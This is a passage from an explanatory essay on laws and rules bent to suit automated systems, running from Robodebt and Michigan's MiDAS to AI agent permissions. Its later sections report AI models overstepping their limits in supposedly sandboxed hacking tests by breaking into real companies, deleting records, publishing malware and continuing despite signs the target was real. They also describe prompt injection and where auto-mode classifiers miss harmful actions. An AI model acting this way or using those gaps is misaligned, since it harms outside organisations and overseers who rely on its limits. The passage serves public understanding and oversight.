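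A mismatch with tax records was a fair reason to ask someone a question, and some of the debts survived, at least in part, when officials recalculated them from better evidence. But it was unjust to treat a missing answer as proof of a debt. This reversed the burden of proof, as free-fire zones had, though with money at stake instead of lives. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a recipient might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier.

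### What the government knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 paper to ministers stated that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February.

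By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Beach takes this history from the royal commission's findings.

The government left the written rule unchanged but applied a different one. It could instead have asked Parliament to base benefits on average income. That would have been hard on casual workers, but they and their representatives could have argued against it.

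The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it. The royal commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance welfare decisions and that the agency tell senior officials about important rulings. Without such a system, the department could treat each loss as a correction to one person's debt rather than as evidence against the method.

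In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared by consent that her debt was invalid. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000.

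### The royal commission and the settlements

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. One would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, and another would require the legal advice to be attached. For automated decisions, Holmes wanted a clear way to seek a review, a plain-language explanation, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

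Under a first settlement that the court approved in 2021, the government paid recipients about A$112 million on top of refunding what it had collected. The royal commission then released thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim never went to trial because the government agreed to a second settlement.

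Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 people have registered. If all of them qualified, the remaining compensation would average about A$3,500 each. People who repaid some of a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The last payments are due in July 2028.

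The two settlements could cost A$660.5 million on top of the refunds. But for several years the recipients had paid for the errors, so the department had little financial reason to look for them.

### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan also automated its benefit checks when money was short. Unemployment there had peaked at 15.3%, and the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Government Technology reported that until August 2015 MiDAS ruled on fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, without human backup.

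Fraud requires intent to deceive. A computer can find two records that disagree, but the cause may be a typing error, an employer's mistake or a misunderstood form. Treating a mismatch as fraud redefines fraud, much as treating black clothing as proof that someone is a guerrilla redefines "guerrilla".

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the fully automated cases, which matches a 93% error rate in a group of about 21,500. It was also reviewing another 28,000 findings in which people had played some part, and those had a lower but still significant error rate. The evidence therefore doesn't support applying the 93% rate to every case, which would give about 50,000 false accusations. Human involvement probably helped,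 although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The state's Auditor General found separately that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal. People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so this does not confirm the 93% figure. It also leaves out people who didn't know there was a finding to appeal. According to Michigan Public (2016), the auditor found that the agency had never notified many of the accused. Blanche Jackson won her appeal, but the state still said she owed $4,000. People falsely accused waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

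### Policy altered in code

Several years before either scheme, the law professor Danielle Citron warned in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers change rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. A programmer might, for example, leave out all of a rule's exceptions. The new version then applies to everyone, though nobody has debated it and the people it affects cannot read it.

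Her main example was Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Others gave food stamps to students who did not qualify. The programmers were so slow to fix the rules that caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result.

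In 2005 a missing menu option in Florida's online benefits application in effect changed a rule. State law allowed relatives to claim benefits on a child's behalf, but the application had no option for such claims. Caseworkers could not help, because the website was the only way to apply.

Colorado's errors seem to have been accidents, whereas Australian officials had legal advice that their rule might be unlawful. Better testing would have caught many of Colorado's mistakes but would not have stopped Robodebt, which calculated averages as its designers intended.

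Citron also predicted that agencies would come to prefer policies that are easy to code, even when there are good reasons for a more nuanced rule. She reports that technology staff in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Denmark has adopted that preference openly. In January 2018 all the parties in its parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", meaning that computers can administer them in whole or in part. Since July 2018, ministries have had to assess every bill against seven principles, including simple rules, shared definitions across government and the possibility of automated decisions.

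This has advantages over Robodebt, because the simplification happens before the law takes effect, in a text that the opposition, journalists and the people affected can read. Clear criteria can also protect people from an official's whims. Gøtze (2024), who writes about the risks to the rule of law, accepts that digital-ready legislation makes administration more efficient and promotes equal treatment.

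The Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) recommends keeping human discretion for some decisions, such as how often a divorced parent sees a child. In other areas, a ministry could write fixed criteria for common cases and leave unusual ones to a caseworker. Citizens keep their right to be given reasons for decisions, their right to complain, and the protections that European data-protection law attaches to automated decisions.

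One example in the guidance shows how easily making a rule clearer can change it. The agency contrasts "majority of the year", which people may interpret differently, with "more than 250 calendar days per year", which a computer can check. Since 183 days is most of a year, a drafter who replaced the first phrase with the second would exclude everybody with between 183 and 250 days. The agency was only illustrating two kinds of wording, and a member of parliament could at least see the number and object to it, whereas in Colorado the equivalent number would have been somewhere in the code.

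Citron's worry still applies, because a ministry that departs from the principles has to explain why in the notes to its bill. Making an exception for an unusual group of people therefore takes more justification than leaving the group out.

Two laws that the Danish government presents as successes changed the rules to suit machines. Danish cities restrict older diesel vehicles, and cameras now check number plates against a register. A camera can identify the vehicle but not the driver, so parliament made the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility. This shifts the burden to the owner, but the burden is fairly light because most owners know who was driving.

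The other law concerns debts to the state. Authorities had recorded millions of them inconsistently, and checking each by hand would have taken enormous effort. Parliament let the tax ministry apply standard assumptions where there was reasonable doubt about the data, and postponed the date after which the debts would expire. These changes made automatic deductions from wages easier. The law is uncomfortably similar to Robodebt, except that parliament authorised it. Its fairness depends largely on whether the assumptions favour the debtor or the state. In Australia, the royal commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts.

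There is little evidence of benefits. The Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) surveyed interest groups and researchers on whether the policy had helped. Half thought it had helped digitisation respect citizens' legal certainty at least to some extent, while a third saw little or no effect. On efficiency, 47% thought it had helped at least to some extent and 26% saw little or no effect. Between 57% and 71% of senior officials saw some benefit, depending on the question, but the percentages suggest that only about seven officials answered. These are all opinions, and nobody measured whether the new laws led to fewer wrong decisions.

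### How walking in the street became an offence

American cities in the 1920s faced a comparable choice about a much simpler machine, the car. Fast cars could not reliably stop for children playing in the road, so cities could either slow the cars down or keep children off the road.

At first, the law mostly favoured children over drivers. Everyone had a right to use the street by custom and common law, and judges held drivers mostly responsible for safety. About three-quarters of the people killed by traffic in cities were pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour.

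The car industry campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The historian Peter Norton (2007) argues in *Street Rivals* that motoring groups learned from the scare that they had to change what people thought streets were for. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already argued that they should persuade the public that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon."

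One of their tools was the insult "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to walk properly in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking, and at a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown. In Los Angeles, the motor industry dominated the commission behind a strict traffic code that took effect in January 1925. The code required pedestrians downtown to use crosswalks and obey signals. At first, police enforced it by blowing whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them.

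In return, the code let pedestrians raise a hand to stop approaching cars where there was no signal. The Los Angeles Times reported that "nobody was hurt" because pedestrians didn't believe the cars would stop and never tried it.

The industry also changed how accidents were counted. Its national trade association sent newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, decided who had been at fault and sent the statistics back for publication. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, who ran the effort, announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he suspected that this was a smokescreen.

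Industry pressure was not the only reason the rules changed. The defeat in Cincinnati was lopsided, and many people wanted to drive. Separating children from fast traffic probably saved lives, and the Los Angeles motoring club promoted tunnels so children could walk to school safely. But slower cars would also have saved lives, and the burden would have fallen on drivers. Under the new rules, pedestrians lost the use of most of the street and often got the blame if a car hit them there. California ticketed jaywalkers in large numbers for decades. In 2023 it barred police from doing so unless there was an immediate danger of a collision.

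### Should pedestrians adapt to self-driving cars?

In 2018 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and supporter of self-driving cars, told The Verge that pedestrians could do some of the adapting. The reporter had asked whether a self-driving car could cope with someone on a pogo stick. Ng thought that many of the cars could do so at a crosswalk, but that bouncing along a highway would be dangerous anyway. He said companies should work with the government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to solve the pogo stick problem.

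In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was so appalled by the suggestion that people should learn to behave better around self-driving cars that he pretended it had been misattributed. Companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths. If everyone could simply learn to behave better, Brooks wrote, the government should ask them to do it now and prevent the roughly 35,000 annual deaths on American roads without any new cars. He noted that driverless trains usually run behind glass walls or on tracks that nobody can reach. He expected cities to confine self-driving cars to particular areas before they accepted poor safety around people.

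Ng's request was milder than Brooks made it sound. Drivers already rely on other people to obey the law, and pedestrians constantly adjust to cars. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, Brad Templeton describes a pedestrian who plans to cross just behind a passing car, but the driver brakes and waves them across in front. Both lose time because each misread the other, and a more predictable car might help.

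Still, a car must be able to detect people even when they are not crossing lawfully. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had not designed its software to allow for jaywalking pedestrians. The engineers had, in effect, built the 1920s rule about where people should walk into the software.

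### Limits on the car

Brooks's prediction about confined areas was largely right. A vehicle may drive itself only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. The domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and not in snow. If conditions no longer fit the domain, a car with no human driver has to bring itself to a safe stop.

Limiting where and in what conditions a self-driving car operates is an honest way of changing the setting, provided that somebody checks that the car performs well within those limits and stays inside them. The limits apply to the car and place no new duty on anyone else. A child who runs into the road there has not entered a forbidden zone, and the car must still avoid hitting them. When heavy fog stops the cars, the company loses the fares.

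Tesla relaxed the stop-sign rule for some of its cars, but the regulator made it reverse the change through a recall. American drivers often roll slowly through stop signs. From October 2020, Tesla let cars with its experimental Full Self-Driving software do the same at up to 5.6 miles an hour at some junctions, if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The driver was still supposed to supervise.

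After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles in early 2022 and used a software update to remove a feature that let them roll through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature and could argue that its cars were behaving like ordinary careful drivers. But the law required a full stop, and common practice among drivers did not exempt the cars. The feature also relied on the car's ability to detect people, while a full stop protects even those it fails to detect.

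Other rules have changed since then, some of them sensibly. Federal vehicle standards assume a human driver. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to rewrite its requirements for gear controls, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and lights to allow for vehicles without manual controls. Wipers let a driver see out, so removing them from a car that nobody drives takes no protection away from pedestrians, as long as the car's sensors stay clean.

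A change to the crash-reporting rules in June 2025 is harder to defend. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They must still report crashes involving deaths, serious injuries, airbag deployments, pedestrians or cyclists. But a drop in reported crashes after that date would not by itself mean that the systems had become safer.

California had a different gap, because its traffic tickets were designed for human drivers. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine, so its effect depends on whether the department uses its power to restrict or suspend the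 company's permit.

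## How AI agents are given permission to act, 2024–2026

Traffic law defines a full stop, and a regulator can order a recall of cars that don't make one. An AI agent that writes software or handles someone's email has no equivalent of traffic law. Its limits come mostly from the company that sells it and the person who uses it, and either can change them within hours.

They have five main ways of setting those limits. Instructions describe the task and anything the agent must leave alone. Tool permissions determine what it can use. For example, it might be allowed to read every file in a project but not to send anything over the internet. A human approval step makes the agent wait for someone to click yes before it takes a risky action. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside. A classifier (here, a second AI model that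 sorts actions into safe and unsafe) can approve or block each action in place of a person.

Instructions, sandboxes and human approval fail in different ways. An instruction works only if the agent follows it. A sandbox can hold even a disobedient agent if it is fully sealed. Human approval depends on the person reading what they are asked to approve.

### Why people stopped reading the prompts

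Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

An experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

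The testers had no data of their own at stake, so someone looking after a real company database might do better. But the decline over a session looks very much like fatigue.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do seem to read questions that are worth reading. That suggests asking fewer and better questions, but many users had turned the questions off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

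### How the automatic check works

In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March, a classifier decides which actions to approve. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

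The written rules are strict. The user's request sets what the agent may do, and anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch. This puts the burden on the agent, much as the presumption of civilian status puts it on the attacker. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to a human.

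The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter set to block uncertain cases. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags, which cut the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%.

The second stage also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the quick filter to 17% with the full check. On 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic had accepted more risk in return for fewer interruptions, and it deserves some credit for publishing both effects.

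The 17% amounts to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a deletion, but then treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it. The engineering post calls this "approval-shaped evidence". The classifier accidentally categorised something that resembled consent as consent.

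Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a far worse result, a miss rate of 81%. The test used 128 ambiguous scenarios, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the test did expose a gap, because many of the risky changes were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks.

### When passing the check becomes the standard

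Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of them go beyond what the user wanted. The check catches 40 of those 50. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, it also wrongly refuses about 40 of the other 9,950.

| | Exceeded what the user wanted | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,910 | 9,920 |

Ten unwanted actions get through each day, or 3,650 a year. The company could truthfully report that the check catches 80% of unwanted actions, or that 99.9% of the actions it allows are fine. But if "acceptable" gradually comes to mean "passed the check", all 9,920 allowed actions are acceptable by definition, and the recorded error is zero even though ten unwanted actions got through. The log will also list 80 dangerous actions as prevented, although half of them were harmless.

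To find the ten, somebody has to review allowed actions without relying on the check. A reviewer who picked actions at random would have to read about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Few companies will pay for that every day, so the reported count could stay at zero for a long time without anyone lying.

Anthropic has not made this mistake in its published tests, which measure the classifier against actions already identified as harmful, but it did change the comparison.

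### As safe as the average user

In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in the announcement it asked whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

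Auto mode does much better than that user. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total to just 943.

This argument is strong because a safeguard protects nobody if people approve every request without reading it. Users who had already disabled the checks are better off with auto mode, which also suspends the very broad rules that some of them had written.

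However, the average user performed badly partly because Claude Code's frequent permission prompts wore people out, and that performance became the standard for judging the new design. The 2008 Navy report on armed robots proposed a similar standard, under which a robot would only have to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A harder test would compare the new design with a person who reviewed only the few actions that mattered, as users already do with plans. Anthropic's announcement includes no such test.

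Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may use it for different work.

Productivity was a motive as well as safety, because an agent can't work while it waits for a user's approval. Anthropic says that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

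### Hidden instructions in web pages

Someone can plant text on a web page to redirect an agent that reads it. Developers call this prompt injection. A user who asked the agent to summarize the page may never see the planted text.

Anthropic uses two defences against attempts to take over the agent. One scans pages, files and other incoming material, and adds a warning when something looks like such an attempt. The other is the classifier, which is never given the page. If a page did lead the agent to try to send private files to a stranger, the classifier would be given only the attempt to send files somewhere the user had not mentioned, and should block it.

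Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested this by running 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of the company's coding agent. OpenAI updated that mode shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

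Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.4% even if the attempts were independent. It could be higher, because ten repetitions of the same scenario are not really independent. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker can tune them against the current one and needs only one success.

Anthropic's August announcement says that auto mode relies on classifiers and "therefore does not eliminate risk", but the company's advice on using it has become narrower. When auto mode was an optional preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. The August announcement omits that advice and recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which a business's customers depend on.

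Accepting some of this risk is reasonable, because an agent that could read nothing from outside would be of little use. But many people have accepted it by leaving a default setting unchanged. If a planted instruction succeeds, they and anyone whose data they hold bear the loss.

### The tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sandboxed. All four had used Irregular, a firm that tests how well AI models can hack. In these tests, known as capture the flag, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Developers run them before release to learn what a model can do, so they leave off the safeguards that would normally block hacking.

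OpenAI had prompted the search by disclosing on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Irregular's tests, the models did not have to escape, because someone had left the internet connected.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within two days. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in records that the first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, reports that a much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

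| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
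| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software in a public code library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Only September's account of the Opus 4.7 incident, not July's, mentions the deleted records.

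Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, according to a CNN report that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI described a similar case, in which the fictional target's name matched a real web address and OpenAI's model attacked the real site.

Last, on 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional company again shared its name with a real one, and that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies. Google said that the break-ins did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

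### The false statement and the evidence against it

Two things went wrong in the Claude incidents, for different reasons. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false. The models then encountered a lot of evidence to the contrary, but most of them continued.

The first failure was by the people who set up the tests. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company discovered the open connection until July. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in bounds. A model that believed what it had been told could conclude that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 reasoned in nearly this way when it treated a company it knew to be real as a permitted target because the company was reachable and had the right name. Soldiers in Vietnam's free-fire zones started from a similar premise,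 that anyone they found there was a permitted target.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed this failure, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model during a test.) By September it had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written, and it faulted the models themselves for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

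The best evidence comes from a run of Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated. Researchers later showed the evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% of its actions as taking place on a real system.

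The researchers also restarted the run from key moments and changed what the model saw. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger hints raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger hints. Telling it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

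In another test, relevant to any developer who relies on instructions, a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since reading it. The exact percentages are uncertain, because AI models graded much of the output and a model restarted in the middle of an attack may be more likely to continue it. Even so, these results are hard to attribute entirely to the false statement.

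The experiments also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When researchers reran the internal model from similar points, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

A British case helps to separate the two failures further. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of the runs (8%) agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet but had not explicitly told them what they must not do there. The limits were vague in both cases, so clearer ones might have prevented some of the harm in each.

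Anthropic now asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the old sentence becomes false, but the new one still forbids using it. Anthropic also asks partners to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and to confirm that the challenge can be solved, since an agent with no reachable target tends to look for one elsewhere.

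These are honest ways to restrict a machine, because the operator has to do the checking. They came after Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment.

Newer models behave better but not reliably. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

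### How many incidents, and who had to be told

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". The firm gives no total but says such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, at least from the point of view of the companies the models broke into. Irregular also traces the issue to a single test scenario, but in Anthropic's July account, each of the three incidents involved a different scenario.

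Irregular's argument has some merit as an explanation of the cause. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers independently losing control of their models would be very different from one supplier misconfiguring its tests. The victims may also overlap, since Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so an outsider cannot get a total by adding up the developers' figures.

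The rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably accurate but not very informative, because in most simulations the model had a working target inside the sandbox and no reason to leave. Irregular has not published the more useful rate, which is how often a model attacks outsiders when it can't reach its target and has internet access.

Google's reason for not disclosing the break-ins is more troubling. It did not regard them as misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. Google called the episode "mistaken identity", and its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time.

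Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini had already got in. Anthropic also blamed the setup at first and changed its view only after weeks of experiments, so Google's verdict would be more convincing if similar experiments supported it. Disclosure shouldn't depend on whether the model was misaligned, because a company whose systems it entered has the same interest in knowing either way. Google eventually told the three companies, but the public found out only after the Wall Street Journal approached Google, about seven weeks after Irregular had notified the developers.

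Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not commented publicly when the account appeared, so either the statement was wrong or Irregular did not count Google as a relevant customer.

In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta that such misconfigurations were unacceptable and argued for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Those rules would stop developers from deciding for themselves which break-ins counted.

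### Where the comparison with war fails

This case differs from a free-fire zone in most ways, but the declaration was similar. Someone with authority said that an area contained nothing real, nobody checked, and the mistake harmed outsiders who had agreed to nothing.

The clearest difference is that commanders in Vietnam intended their troops to fire on whoever was in the zone, while Anthropic, Google and the others intended their models to attack fictional companies and gained nothing when the models attacked real ones. The Ninth Infantry Division reported the farmers it killed as a success, whereas Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of a problem.

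The harm was also far less severe. The models stole credentials, copied data and deleted records, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. The damage is still serious for the companies concerned, and a more capable model acting without restrictions in a hospital's systems might do much worse.

Much of the damage an agent does can be undone. Auto mode can sensibly leave edits in a project folder unchecked because a developer can restore an old version of a file. The code library removed the malicious package within about an hour. But nobody can recall leaked data, and a victim can restore a deleted record only if they kept a copy.

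AI developers have the fewest excuses when it comes to disclosure, because a test run leaves a log of each action the model took, whereas nobody kept a reliable record of who died in the Mekong Delta. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records, published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. But the logs belong to the developers, and the two companies that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

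## How the written standards for AI agents have moved, 2025–2026

The developers that keep the logs also write most of the standards their models must meet, and they rewrote many of those standards in 2025 and 2026. Lawmakers and payment companies were changing their rules for automated decisions at the same time. The old texts are usually still available, so anyone can compare them with the new ones. The motives for a change are harder to establish, because a company under pressure from competitors may also have learned something that justified it.

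### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards a model with those abilities needs. The April 2025 revision added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", in context, more protective than the other developer's.

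To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year ask a model for help with a weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 then get the same help from a rival with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards keep only 10 people from getting help, but they burden OpenAI and its honest users as much as before.

This argument works for one company at a time. If every developer adopted the clause, each could lower its standards to slightly above those of the least careful competitor, which would then set the standard for the industry. The argument also covers only misuse. A model that breaks into a hospital by itself does additional harm, whatever rival models are doing.

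Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation. The clause is plainly a response to competition, because a competitor's behaviour triggers it. OpenAI deserves some credit for writing the conditions down in advance, since a company that intended to weaken its safeguards quietly would be unlikely to promise to announce the change.

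OpenAI's later revisions instead tightened its safeguards. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company was rewriting the framework and adding monitoring that adds roughly 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regarded the original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, which required stronger safeguards.

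Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases, like those in aviation, an "aspirational north star", so this was more a long-term goal than a binding rule. Still, better evidence seems to explain these changes well, since the models had become more capable and one set of them had escaped.

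### The model OpenAI did not release

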